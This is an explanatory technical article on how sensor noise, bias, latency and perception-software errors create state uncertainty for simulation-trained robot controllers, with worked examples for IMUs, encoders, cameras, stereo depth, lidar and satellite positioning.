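# Sensor noise and perception errors as sources of state uncertainty for learned controllers

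## The difference between a simulated state and a measured one

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns readings about a machine and its surroundings into motor commands. Engineers build such controllers for legged robots, drones, robot arms and cars. Most of the training happens in simulation, where a fall does no damage, thousands of copies of a robot can train at once, and the program can supply the exact position and speed of every part. A physical machine doesn't have these exact values. Its sensors add noise, offsets, delays and gaps, and the software that interprets the sensors adds more errors, so the controller has to act on figures that are always somewhat wrong, a condition engineers call state uncertainty.

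### One number on two paths

The forward speed of a walking robot is a good example of the difference between a simulated state and a measured one, because a simulator already computes it, while few legged robots carry a sensor that measures it directly.

In simulation, a controller can receive its state directly from the physics engine, without any measurement. Humanoid is a standard practice task in which a two-legged figure must walk forward as fast as possible without falling. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used by robotics researchers. The task's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, lists the 348 numbers that the controller receives at each step. Entry 22, counting from zero, is the torso's forward velocity in metres per second. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the engine's state consists mainly of an array of positions and an array of velocities, which the engine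 advances from one time step to the next. The task copies the torso's forward velocity from the velocity array, so the controller receives the current value, exact to the precision of a 64-bit number.

On a real robot, software has to infer the speed, and it has two partial ways to do so. One is to add up the acceleration measured by an accelerometer over time, which gives the change in speed. But an accelerometer also registers gravity, and the software must know the torso's tilt to subtract it. If the tilt estimate is off by one degree, about 0.17 m/s² of gravity remains in the forward acceleration, which adds up to a speed error of 1.7 m/s over ten seconds.

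The software can also estimate the torso's speed from the legs. Encoders measure the joint angles, and the software uses these and their rates of change to compute how fast a foot moves backward relative to the torso. If the foot is stationary on the ground, the torso must be moving forward at that same speed (after a correction for the torso's rotation, which a gyroscope measures). The estimate is wrong if the foot slips. For example, if the foot slides backward at 0.2 m/s as it pushes off, the computed speed is 0.2 m/s too high, even if the contact sensor correctly registers that the foot is touching the floor.

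A state estimator is software that combines sensor readings over time to estimate the machine's own motion. The standard example is the Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the new speed from the old speed and the measured acceleration. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards a measurement, here the speed from the legs, by an amount that depends on how uncertain each figure is. Say the prediction is 1.00 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the leg measurement is 1.20 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter weighs by variance, the square of the standard deviation, so the measurement gets a weight of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2 and the corrected speed is 1.04 m/s. An engineer chose the standard deviation of 0.2 m/s in advance. The basic filter cannot detect that this figure is wrong on ice, so it gives a slipping foot the same weight as a firm one. Each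 estimate also starts from the one before, so a single bad correction affects several later steps.

The result still has to reach the policy. mjlab's *Observation History and Delay*, part of the documentation of a robot-learning framework that uses MuJoCo, names WiFi and USB links as causes of delay, and mentions a camera that refreshes 30 times a second beside encoders that refresh 100 times. If a speed arrives 40 milliseconds late while the robot accelerates at 2 m/s², it is 0.08 m/s out of date, however good the earlier stages were. The whole route looks like this:

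motion → sensor → transmission → state estimator or other software → observation → policy → motor command

Every arrow before the policy can introduce an error. The usual simulated task jumps from the motion straight to the observation.

### States, observations and policies

The *state*, s, is the true physical condition of the machine and its surroundings that matters for control, such as positions, velocities and which feet touch the ground. The *observation*, o, is the set of numbers or images that the controller actually receives at a time step. One equation connects them:

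o = h(s) + e

Here h(s) is the reading that perfect, instantaneous sensing would give, and e is the *observation error*. For forward speed, h(s) is the true speed. In Humanoid, e is zero.

A *policy* is the learned controller, a mapping from observations to actions, which in Humanoid are 17 joint torques. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. Humanoid gives 5 points for staying upright, adds 1.25 times the forward speed, and deducts a little for large torques and hard contacts. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward. The simulator calculates the forward speed from the exact displacement of the figure's centre of mass, so even the reward depends on information that a robot outdoors does not have.

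Theorists usually describe the controller's task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. In an MDP, the policy receives the state s itself.

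A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, and the policy receives only the observation. The best action then generally depends on the history of readings and actions, because earlier ones help to identify the present state. The modeller has to include an encoder offset that stays the same for an hour as a hidden part of the state, because it is not drawn at random again at each step. A delay also requires past values in the state. Zhang and colleagues replace probabilities with the most harmful error within a stated limit, which the fixed probabilities of a POMDP cannot express.

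### Kinds of error and where they arise

*Jitter* is zero-mean error that takes a new value at each time step, such as the scatter of accelerometer readings around the correct value while a robot stands still. *Bias* is error that stays constant for an episode or longer, as when a knee encoder mounted one degree off reads one degree too high all day. *Drift* is error that grows or wanders slowly, as when a gyroscope's zero point shifts while the chip warms up.

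*Dropout* is a reading that is missing, frozen or replaced by a default value. A laser rangefinder pointed at open sky gets no echo, but the observation still needs a number in its place. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the simulated rangefinder outputs −1, an impossible distance, when its ray hits nothing. *Latency* is the delay between a measurement and the controller acting on it, for example the 40 milliseconds that a camera image might spend on a USB cable. Usage varies between programs. *Sensors*, the sensor guide for the Genesis simulator, lists "jitter" next to noise and delay, where it means random variation in the delay.

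The misaligned encoder is a sensor fault, while the error from the sliding foot arises in software. The encoders and accelerometer may all give correct readings, but the speed estimate is wrong because the software assumed the foot was at rest. Similarly, an object detector can miss a pedestrian in a sharp camera image. Software that turns raw sensor data into objects, poses or maps is called a *perception module*, and the term also covers state estimators. Distinguishing sensor faults from software errors matters in practice because a better encoder would fix the offset, but a better camera might not help the detector at all.

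Errors in the simulator's physics are different from errors in the measured state. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, or the simulated torso weighs two kilograms too little, the transition probabilities are wrong, and the robot moves in ways that training did not prepare it for even when every reading is exact. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. Their setting changes only the observations and leaves the true state alone, whereas a *robust* MDP, which suits altered masses or lengths, changes the transition probabilities but still gives the policy the true state. Laboratories can often tell the two kinds of error apart with motion-capture cameras, which supply nearly exact positions and speeds. A fault that disappears under motion capture probably came from the observations, while one that remains suggests a problem with the physics or the motors. The two kinds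 of error interact on the real machine, because a slippery floor changes the motion and also makes the speed estimate less accurate.

The table compares what a policy typically receives in an unmodified simulated task with what it receives on hardware.

| Property | Simulated input | Real input |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | The engine's own value | Sensor noise, offsets and rounding, plus mistakes of interpretation |
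| Timing | All entries describe the current step | Entries arrive late, by unequal amounts and at unequal rates |
| Completeness | Every entry arrives at every step | Entries go missing, freeze or take default values |
| Correlation over time | No error; noise, if a designer adds it, is usually independent from step to step | Bias, drift and estimator errors persist over many steps |
| Dependence on the state | No error; added noise usually has the same spread whatever the robot does | Errors grow with impacts, slips, fast turns or poor light |
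| Measurability | Anything the engine computes | Only what a sensor detects or software can infer |

Designers can easily overlook whether a real robot could measure everything in a simulated state. Of the 348 observation entries in the simulated Humanoid task, 130 describe the masses and inertias of the body parts, and 78 describe the external forces and torques on them. Hardly any robots can measure the force on each of their limbs. Designers can switch these entries off, but they are on by default. A policy that learned to use them cannot run on a robot until something else supplies them.

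### What simulators supply by default

According to the Farama Foundation, the eleven MuJoCo tasks in Gymnasium, which include Humanoid, are random only in their initial state. Humanoid's one noise setting shifts the starting positions and velocities by up to 0.01. After that, the engine is deterministic and the readings are exact.

MuJoCo offers many simulated sensors. Some resemble real parts, such as the gyroscope and the accelerometer. Others have no common counterpart, such as the "velocimeter", which returns linear velocity directly. The joint sensors copy values that the engine has already computed. Each sensor has a noise attribute, which defaults to zero, but in current versions even a nonzero value adds no noise. MuJoCo only stores the number for the user's convenience. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2024) dates this change to version 3.1.4, released in April 2024. The developers could not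 make the random numbers reproducible across threads, considered noise to be the user's responsibility, and knew of nobody who was using the feature. An engineer who follows an older tutorial and writes a standard deviation into the model file therefore trains on noiseless data, with no warning in the results. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 3.5.0, released in February 2026, did add timing effects, by introducing delays for sensors and actuators and letting sensors run more slowly than the simulation.

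Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots on graphics processors, can apply noise to observations but doesn't by default. Its configuration code has two settings that must be changed to turn noise on. Each observation term has a noise setting, which defaults to none, and each group of terms has a switch named enable_corruption, which defaults to false. While the switch is off, the framework ignores any noise set for the terms. The noise types in Isaac Lab's *noise_cfg* source code include a constant offset, uniform noise and Gaussian noise, which the framework can add to a reading or multiply it by. Isaac Lab's *Release Notes* also list a model that gives each entry in an observation its own bias.

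Particular tasks can override these defaults. A user's configuration in *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, turns corruption on and adds uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the robot's linear velocity. This noise is drawn independently at each step, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 m/s. At 50 steps a second, averaging over half a second reduces that to about 0.01 m/s, but it would not reduce the sliding foot's 0.2 m/s error if that error lasted the whole half second. A policy can therefore cope well with this noise by smoothing its inputs, without ever having trained on the errors that a real estimator makes.

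mjlab keeps the same on-off switch and documents the order of its steps. In mjlab's *Observations* each value passes through noise, clipping, scaling, delay and history, in that order, so a delayed reading keeps the noise it had when the simulated sensor captured it. The designer converts latency into whole control steps: 40 milliseconds at 50 steps a second is a lag of 2. The default lag is zero. mjlab also offers joint positions with an encoder bias.

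Simulators from the older robotics tradition, which engineers use to test whole software systems, tend to model sensors in more detail. Gazebo's *Noise Class Reference* lists settings for a bias drawn from a Gaussian distribution and for a second bias that varies slowly, with an adjustable correlation time. MVSim adds white noise and a wandering bias to each axis of its accelerometer and gyroscope, although the wandering part is zero unless the user sets it. Genesis can apply optional noise, drift and delay to each sensor at that sensor's own rate.

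The add-on library Robust Gymnasium includes an *Observation Disruptor* that offers Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a constant shift for tasks like Humanoid. In its sample code, the random options draw a single number and add it to the entire observation, so a joint angle in radians and a velocity in metres per second change by the same amount at the same time. Real sensors do not fail in that pattern. Most of the built-in options also do not reproduce the error caused by a slipping foot, because they draw errors independently of what the robot is doing. To simulate that error, an engineer has to run the state estimator on simulated sensor readings, or measure how the estimator fails on the real robot and imitate the pattern.

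## Measuring the errors of the sensors

The noise values in a simulator should come from measurements of the robot's sensors. A useful measurement covers how large an error is, how long it lasts and what makes it worse. A gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second does little harm if its sign changes at random with every reading, but a lot if it lasts for an hour. Many errors also grow when the robot shakes, turns quickly or drives into fog.

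### Inertial units

An *inertial measurement unit* (IMU) contains a gyroscope, which measures the rate of rotation, and an accelerometer. Most robots carry inexpensive chips in which both sensors track tiny silicon masses on springs. Heat makes the masses tremble and the amplifiers add electrical noise, which together produce *white noise*, or jitter with equal power at every frequency. Temperature and mechanical stress also deform the silicon, and the electronics fluctuate slowly. These effects shift the sensors' zero point, giving them a bias that drifts.

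Manufacturers quote a gyroscope's white noise as a density, for example 0.005 degrees per second per root hertz. At this density, the average of t seconds of readings has a standard deviation of 0.005/√t degrees per second. At 200 readings per second, each reading covers 1/200 of a second, so its standard deviation is 0.005 × √200, or about 0.07 degrees per second. *IMU Error Modeling Tutorial* (Farrell, Silva and colleagues, 2021) derives this conversion. An engineer who enters 0.005 as the standard deviation of each reading understates the simulated gyroscope's noise by a factor of 14.

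Suppose a robot computes its heading by adding up the gyroscope's readings for 60 seconds. Random errors partly cancel, so the noise contribution grows with the square root of time, while a bias of 0.1 degrees per second adds the same amount every second:

noise: 0.005 × √60 ≈ 0.04 degrees

bias: 0.1 × 60 = 6 degrees

The error from the bias exceeds the error from the noise after 2.5 milliseconds, but the bias is easy to reduce. If the robot stands still for a minute before it starts, the average reading gives the bias to within about 0.0006 degrees per second, and the software can subtract it. The correction holds until the chip's temperature changes. For the BMI088, a chip for drones and robots, Bosch Sensortec's *Inertial Measurement Unit* gives a typical zero offset of ±1 degree per second and a temperature drift of ±0.015 degrees per second per kelvin. Five kelvins of warming could therefore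 add a bias of 0.075 degrees per second, which would cause a heading error of 4.5 degrees in a minute.

Data sheets are a reasonable starting point, but their noise figures differ a lot. Bosch Sensortec lists a gyroscope noise of 0.014 degrees per second per root hertz for the BMI088, while TDK InvenSense's *ICM-42688-P* lists 0.0028. Tokmas sells a different chip under the same part number as TDK's, and its data sheet, *ICM-42688-P* (2026), lists 0.009, about three times the TDK figure. An engineer who looks up the noise figure by part number alone could easily pick the wrong one.

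Accelerometer bias is harder to measure than gyroscope bias. As *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) points out, a gyroscope on a table should read almost zero, but an accelerometer on a slightly sloping table can give the same reading as a biased one on a level table. The BMI088's typical offset of 0.02 g gives the same reading as a tilt of 1.1 degrees. One way to separate bias from slope is to turn the sensor 180 degrees on the same spot and average the two readings. The slope's contribution changes sign and the bias does not, so the average is the bias.

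### The Allan deviation

The *Allan deviation* is a statistic that separates white noise from slow drift in a single recording from a motionless sensor. The standard deviation mixes the two, and for a drifting sensor it depends on how long the recording lasts.

1. Fix the sensor to something heavy and record it for hours at a steady temperature. Farrell and colleagues recommend the lowest basement floor and a vibration-isolating mount, because a desk on an upper floor moves with the building. In Inertial Sense's *Allan Deviation*, the maker's test of its IMX-6 unit, the recording ran for 24 hours at 1,000 readings per second and 25 °C.
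2. Choose a window length τ, such as one second, and average the readings within each window.
3. Take the difference between each average and the average of the window that follows it. Square the differences, find their mean and halve it. The square root of the result is the Allan deviation for that τ.
4. Repeat with longer and longer windows, and plot the results against τ with logarithmic scales on both axes.

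In symbols, with ū for a window's average and angle brackets for the mean over the recording:

σ²(τ) = ½ ⟨(ū_next − ū)²⟩

The factor of one half is there because the difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of either one. A constant bias cancels in the subtraction and does not appear in the plot, so the engineer has to measure it separately.

The curve usually falls, levels off and then rises. Farrell and colleagues explain how to read each part.

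| Part of the curve | Cause | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, slope −½ | White noise, which averaging reduces | The height of this line at τ = 1 s is the noise density, N |
| Flat | *Bias instability*, a slow fluctuation of the zero point | Divide the lowest value by 0.664 |
| Rising, slope +½ | A random walk of the bias, in which small random changes accumulate | Extend the line back to τ = 3 s and read its height |

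For a gyroscope with N = 0.005, the curve passes through 0.005 degrees per second at one second. If it flattens near 0.001 after about 25 seconds, averaging for longer will not improve the estimate of the bias.

*The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Schubert, Goll and colleagues, 2018) reports a 111-hour recording of a motionless Bosch BMI160. The researchers fitted the falling line to windows between 0.02 and 1 second and found a gyroscope noise of about 0.0046 degrees per second per root hertz, a third below the manufacturer's typical value of 0.0069. They fitted the rising line between 1,000 and 6,000 seconds, where it matched the data less well, and they suggest temperature may be the reason. When they ran motion-tracking software on data from the same sensor, they entered larger noise values than they had measured, to allow for vibration and other effects missing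 from a still recording.

Long windows need a long recording because a short one contains too few of them to compare. By Farrell and colleagues' rule of thumb, a point at τ = 1,000 seconds is uncertain by about 37% after one hour of data and 8% after 24 hours. According to *Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data* (2023), the standard approach, in IEEE standards 647 and 952, also relies on a person's judgement to interpret the straight stretches of the curve.

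To use the result in a simulator, the engineer needs a formula that generates similar errors. White noise is simple. For the flat part, a common choice is a *Gauss–Markov process*, a bias that wanders at random but tends to return to zero:

b_next = exp(−Δt / T) × b + a small random number

Here Δt is the time step and T is the correlation time, roughly how long the bias stays correlated with its earlier value. Gazebo has a setting of this kind for its slowly varying bias. The Allan curve of such a process peaks at 1.89 T, so an engineer can choose T to put the peak near the flat part of the measured curve. Farrell and colleagues started with T at about 32 seconds for one accelerometer, but reduced it to 20 seconds because the contributions of the different errors add up and had made the combined curve too high. They then simulated ten million readings and compared the Allan curve of the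 simulated data with the measured curve.

The same comparison is a good test of any simulated IMU. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) applies it to Stonefish, a simulator for underwater robots, using more than nine hours of data from a real unit. White noise dominated the original simulated gyroscope, which lacked the real unit's slow drift. A new model with adjustable drift matched the real unit much more closely.

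### Vibration and saturation

Vibration on a working machine can be far larger than the noise recorded while the sensor is still. *Motor Angular Speed Preintegration for Multirotor UAV State Estimation* (2026) describes a hovering drone whose measured acceleration had a standard deviation of 3.26 m/s², with strong peaks at the propellers' frequencies. By comparison, the BMI088's quoted accelerometer noise is about 0.024 m/s² at 200 readings per second. On the smaller drone in *MIRA* (2026), the standard deviation rose from 1.62 m/s² in hover to 3.28 m/s² at touchdown. A simulated accelerometer with the same noise spread throughout the flight would not reproduce this increase.

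Vibration that is too fast for the sampling rate can also look like slow motion, an effect called *aliasing*. At 200 readings per second, a vibration at 195 Hz produces the same sequence of values as one at 5 Hz, and no later filter can separate them. The drone in *Flight-Ready LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Embedded Drone Platforms* (2026) had this problem, with motor vibrations between 100 and 300 Hz and an IMU that ran at 200 Hz. A smoothing filter reduced the peak-to-peak noise in its estimated vertical speed from 6.6 to 2.1 m/s. However, the filter's cutoff frequency was about 1.6 Hz, and a simple filter of that type delays a steadily changing speed by about 0.1 seconds. In a 60-second test flight, the filtered horizontal speeds were within about 0.05 m/s of the truth, but the same delay would cause larger errors in hard manoeuvres.

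An engineer can measure vibration by holding the vehicle in place and running the motors, first at several fixed speeds and then in a slow sweep. *INSANE* (2022), a drone flight dataset, includes such tests with three IMUs. One of them ran at 900 Hz, fast enough to capture vibrations up to 450 Hz without aliasing. The recordings show which motor speeds shake the sensor most and whether a softer mount helps.

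Vibration can also shift an accelerometer's average reading. Analog Devices' *Vibration Rectification in MEMS Accelerometers* explains two causes. One is *saturation*, where the true acceleration exceeds the sensor's range and the output stops at the limit. A ±2 g accelerometer pointing straight up reads 1 g from gravity, which leaves 1 g of range above that reading and 3 g below it. Strong vibration therefore loses only its upper peaks, which lowers the average. In the company's simulation, random vibration of 0.3 g caused no visible shift, but 1 g caused a shift of about −0.1 g. A state estimator that used this reading without correction would gain about 1 m/s of false vertical speed every second. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), propeller vibration on a racing drone pushed acceleration beyond a ±16 g range.

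The other cause is a slight curve in the sensor's response, which adds a term proportional to the square of the acceleration. A vibration averages to zero, but its square does not, so the shift in average output grows with the square of the vibration's strength. Engineers measure this shift on a shaker table by recording the average output at several vibration strengths. Analog Devices warns that software cannot correct it in real time once the sensor is in use. A lower measurement bandwidth can reduce the shift, and clearly did for the company's ADXL355 chip.

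### Joint encoders

An encoder measures a joint's angle by counting marks on a disc or sensing the direction of a magnet. It rounds the angle to a whole number of counts, which is called *quantization*. With 4,096 counts per turn, one count is 0.088 degrees. The rounding error is at most half a count, and its standard deviation is one count divided by √12, or 0.025 degrees, which is small enough for most purposes. An off-centre disc adds an error that repeats with every turn, and loose gears let the joint move a little without changing the reading of an encoder on the motor side.

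The trouble starts when software calculates joint speed from the change in angle between two readings. One count is 0.00153 radians. If the software reads the encoder 1,000 times a second, a change of one count in one millisecond gives a speed of 1.53 rad/s, and no change gives zero. A joint that turns steadily at 0.5 rad/s therefore appears to stand still for two readings and then jump to three times its true speed. For a foot 30 centimetres from the joint, these jumps are spikes of 0.46 m/s. The general formula is:

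smallest speed step = angle of one count / time between readings

Faster sampling thus makes the problem worse. *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (Sun and Mao, 2026) identifies encoder quantization and differencing as a cause of such spikes in the foot speeds that legged robots use to estimate their own motion. *Propagation of Joint Space Quantization Error to Operational Space Coordinates* analyses how rounding errors in several joints combine into errors in the position and speed of a hand or tool. The combined error depends on the limb's pose, so a single noise level for the foot is only an approximation.

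Software can reduce the spikes, but this adds delay. Taking the difference over 20 milliseconds cuts the step to 0.077 rad/s, but it gives the average speed over that period, which is on average 10 milliseconds old. In *Modelling and Hovering Stabilisation of a Free-Rotating Wing UAV* (2024), a filter that estimates angle and speed together gave a much cleaner speed than simple differencing, with a slight delay. *Velocity and Acceleration Estimation for Optical Incremental Encoders*, by Merry, van de Molengraft and Steinbuch, uses time stamps instead. The electronics record the exact moment of each count, and the software divides the angle between counts by the time between them. At 0.5 rad/s, successive counts are about 3 milliseconds apart, so a clock with microsecond accuracy gives a very precise speed. At very low speeds, the next count may take a long time to arrive, and the estimate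 becomes outdated in the meantime.

A simple test is to drive the joint at several constant speeds and log the angle and the calculated speed. The log should come from the same software that will feed the policy, because the filter determines most of the error's shape. When speed is calculated by differencing angles, successive errors are not independent. An overestimate tends to come just before or after an underestimate, because the speeds, summed over time, have to match the total angle the joint has turned.

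### Cameras

A camera pixel counts the electrons that light releases during an exposure. Light arrives as separate photons at random times, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average scatters by √N, and the electronics add a *read noise* of r electrons when they measure the charge. The total is:

noise = √(N + r²)

With a read noise of 5 electrons, a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has about 1% noise and a dark pixel with 100 electrons has about 11%. The bright pixel still has more noise in absolute terms, about 100 electrons compared with 11, so adding the same Gaussian noise to every pixel makes either the shadows too noisy or the bright areas too clean. To measure shot noise and read noise, an engineer photographs an evenly lit white surface twice at each of several exposure times. Subtracting the two images cancels permanent differences between pixels, and half the variance of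 the difference is the noise variance. Plotted against brightness, the noise variance forms a straight line whose slope gives the number of brightness units per electron and whose intercept gives the read noise.

A longer exposure collects more light, but it also increases *motion blur*. For a rotating camera, the length of the blur near the image centre is:

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × rotation rate × exposure time

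A camera with a focal length of 640 pixels, turning at 2 radians per second, smears each point over about 13 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure. Automatic exposure lengthens the exposure in dim light, so a robot that turns quickly indoors may get sharp images at noon and blurred ones in the evening. When the robot drives out of a dark building, the image may be pure white for several frames until the exposure adapts.

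Most inexpensive cameras also have a *rolling shutter*, which reads the image row by row. If the readout takes 16 milliseconds, the same turn moves the scene by about 20 pixels between the first and last rows, and vertical poles appear to lean. An engineer can measure the readout time by filming a lamp that flickers at a known frequency and counting the bright bands. Schubert and colleagues avoided the problem by using global-shutter cameras, which expose all rows at once.

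Lenses darken an image towards its corners, even when the scene is still and well lit. Schubert and colleagues measured this by filming a white wall from different viewpoints. They also used a separate light sensor to set the exposure of their two cameras, so that the same object had the same brightness in both.

### Stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and finds depth by comparing the two images. Let b be the distance between the lenses, f the focal length in pixels, and z the distance to a point. By similar triangles, the point appears f·b/z pixels further left in the right-hand image than in the left-hand one. This shift is the *disparity*, d. Solving for depth gives:

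z = f·b / d

To find the effect of a small disparity error, differentiate:

dz/dd = −f·b / d²

Replacing d with f·b/z turns the right-hand side into −z² / (f·b), so the size of the depth error is:

depth error ≈ z² × disparity error / (f·b)

With a focal length of 640 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, f·b is 32 pixel-metres. A disparity error of 0.1 pixels gives a depth error of about 3 millimetres at 1 metre and 5 centimetres at 4 metres. The approximation holds only for small errors. At 4 metres the disparity is 8 pixels, and a matching error of one pixel gives a measured depth of either 4.57 or 3.56 metres, so the overestimate is larger than the underestimate.

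The formula holds only if the camera has found the right match, which it often cannot do at object edges. For a box at 1 metre in front of a wall at 4 metres, the disparities are 32 and 8 pixels, so a strip of wall 24 pixels wide beside the box is visible to only one camera and has no correct match. The software must leave a hole there or guess. Matching also compares small patches of the image, and a patch on the edge covers both box and wall, so the reported edge may be several pixels from the real one. Blank walls, repeating patterns, glass and glare also cause wrong matches, which can cover large areas.

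Independent Gaussian noise at each pixel is a poor model of a depth camera's errors. Averaging a hundred pixels would reduce such noise tenfold, but it hardly helps when neighbouring pixels have the same error because their patches overlap. Independent noise also wouldn't move the edge of a step, while a real camera might show the step a few centimetres too wide. A walking robot that puts its foot near the apparent edge would then step into the air. *DAWN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot with simulated depth noise and also distinguishes depth errors, which gather at edges and grow with distance, from noise in joint and IMU readings, which is closer to independent.

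A builder can measure the distance-dependent part of the error by pointing the camera at a flat, textured wall at several distances and fitting a plane to each image. The scatter of one pixel's readings over time is jitter, and deviations that stay the same from image to image are bias. The builder can check the plane's distance with a tape measure. Placing a box in front of the wall shows how wide the holes are and how far the edges move. The camera's filters affect all these results. Choi and colleagues count six types of filter with 12 to 24 interacting settings in the software for Intel's RealSense D435i, and the best settings depend on the light, the surfaces and the distance. The measurements therefore apply to the robot only if they are taken with the filter settings it will use.

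### Lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light covers the round trip to an object 15 centimetres away in one nanosecond, so an accuracy of 2 centimetres requires timing to about 0.13 nanoseconds. Electronic noise makes the measured arrival time less precise, especially for weak echoes. In clear air, the echo from a matt surface weakens with the square of the distance. A black car 50 metres away that reflects 10% of the light returns about as much as a white car 150 metres away that reflects 90%. Beyond a certain distance, the black car no longer appears in the data.

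Shiny surfaces cause a different kind of error. A polished car door or a puddle can reflect the lidar's pulse away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the data. If the reflected pulse hits something else and returns by the same path, the lidar reports a nonexistent object behind the shiny surface. The width of the beam also causes errors. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians is 9 centimetres wide at 30 metres, and if it hits both the edge of a pole and the wall behind it, some lidars report a point in the empty space between them.

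Rain, fog and dust produce echoes, mostly at close range, and weaken the echoes from everything behind them. In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, only around 5% of the light remains after the round trip to an object 50 metres away. Ground robots stir up dust with their own wheels or feet, so the error it causes depends on how fast they move.

To measure these effects, an engineer places boards of known reflectivity at known distances and records each beam many times, first in clear air and then in rain, spray or dust. The engineer should count missing and wildly wrong echoes separately from the rest. If 99% of the ranges are accurate to 2 centimetres and 1% are wrong by 10 metres, the overall standard deviation is about 1 metre, which describes neither group. A simulator should draw the ordinary noise, false echoes and gaps separately, and produce the false echoes and gaps in clusters.

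### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. Satellite clock errors and atmospheric delays usually add up to a few metres and change slowly. In cities the larger problem is *multipath*, in which a signal also reaches the receiver after bouncing off a building. The reflected signal has travelled further and distorts the timing of the direct one. If a building blocks the direct signal, the receiver may measure only the reflection, and the measured distance to that satellite can be tens of metres too long.

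Multipath error is hard to filter out because it persists. A robot parked beside a wall may have nearly the same error for minutes, until the satellites have moved across the sky. Averaging ten readings a second therefore barely reduces the error, but makes the position estimate look more precise than it is. When the robot is moving, the error changes from street to street and sometimes jumps by many metres when a satellite disappears behind a roof.

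More advanced receivers compare their signals with those of a base station at a known position, a method called *real-time kinematic* positioning. This removes most of the errors the two receivers share, but not multipath, which differs between their antennas. The drone study on motor speeds used such a system as its reference, with a quoted maximum error of 7 millimetres horizontally and 14 vertically.

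A good first test is to run a stationary antenna at a surveyed point for at least a day. GPS satellites return to nearly the same places in the sky after about 23 hours and 56 minutes, so an error pattern that repeats four minutes earlier the next day is probably caused by multipath, while one that does not is more likely to come from the atmosphere. The builder should then repeat the test on the robot's actual routes, using a reference that does not depend on satellites, such as surveyed markers on the ground.

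### Timing and calibration

Every sensor takes time to deliver a reading. A camera has to finish its exposure, an IMU chip filters its output, and the data then wait in queues on the way to the policy. If the computer stamps each reading with its time of arrival, all these delays become invisible. The size of the resulting error depends on the motion:

timing error ≈ rate of change × unknown delay

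Schubert and colleagues triggered their cameras from the same circuit board that read the IMU, and still found a constant offset of 5.3 milliseconds between the camera and IMU data. In a turn at 2 radians per second, that offset causes an error of 0.6 degrees, or about 7 pixels at a focal length of 640 pixels. It has no effect while the device is still, so it can't be measured at rest.

An engineer can find offsets like this by rotating the device and comparing two measurements of the same motion. Schubert and colleagues calculated rotation rates from motion-capture cameras, shifted them against the gyroscope's readings in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and fitted a parabola around the best match. They repeated this for every recording because the motion-capture system had its own clock. Even good clocks drift apart, and a difference of 20 parts per million in their rates adds up to 72 milliseconds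 in an hour.

When no outside reference exists, the controller's commands can help compare two sensors. The motor-speed study matched measured accelerations with those the drone's controller had requested. The lag was 73 milliseconds for the filtered accelerometer and 63 milliseconds for an estimate from the motor speeds. Both figures include the propellers' response time, so only the 10-millisecond difference between them comes from the sensing. The study attributes this difference mainly to the accelerometer's filter.

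*Calibration errors* are mistakes in the constants that convert raw readings into physical quantities. Some depend on the motion, as timing errors do. If a gyroscope reads 1% too high, a robot that stands still has no error at all, a quarter turn gives 0.9 degrees, and ten full turns in the same direction give 36 degrees. Schubert and colleagues corrected each raw IMU reading with

corrected reading = M × raw reading − bias

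where M is a 3 × 3 matrix that adjusts the scale of each axis and the angles between them. They estimated it by moving the device in all directions in front of a printed grid.

Errors in the recorded position and angle of a sensor matter too. A camera that points 1 degree too low misplaces an object 4 metres away by 7 centimetres. If a knock shifts one lens of the stereo camera described above by the equivalent of half a pixel, every depth it measures near 4 metres is wrong by about 25 centimetres until someone recalibrates it. Some simplifications add little error. Sun and Mao calculated that treating a legged robot's round foot, with a radius of 3 centimetres, as a fixed point on the ground causes an error below about 5 millimetres in normal steps, less than the effects of slipping, timing and encoder rounding.

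Plotting an error against the motion often reveals its source. An angle error proportional to the rotation rate suggests a delay, one proportional to the total angle turned suggests a wrong scale, and one that grows with time even at rest suggests a gyroscope bias.

### A record for each channel

All these measurements can go into one record with an entry for each *channel*, meaning each quantity that the policy receives. The example below is for an outdoor legged robot. The gyroscope, joint and depth errors continue the worked examples, but the satellite errors and most of the latencies are only plausible values.

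| Channel | Size | Correlation time | Dependence on conditions | Failure modes | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation rate | Noise 0.07 deg/s per reading at 200 Hz; bias 0.1 deg/s | Noise: none. Slow drift: 20 s. Bias: a whole run | 0.015 deg/s per kelvin; more noise at each footfall | Saturation in a hard fall | 5 ms |
| Joint speed, differenced over 20 ms | Steps of 0.077 rad/s | About 20 ms, with errors of alternating sign | Relatively worst at low speed | Loose gears, missed counts | 10 ms |
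| Stereo depth | 3 mm at 1 m, 5 cm at 4 m | Jitter: one frame. Lens shift: until recalibration | Distance squared; light; surface texture | Holes and moved edges, wrong matches on blank walls | 60 ms |
| Satellite position | 2 m in the open, 10 m or more between buildings | Seconds when moving, minutes when parked | Buildings, trees | Sudden jumps, loss of signal | 150 ms |

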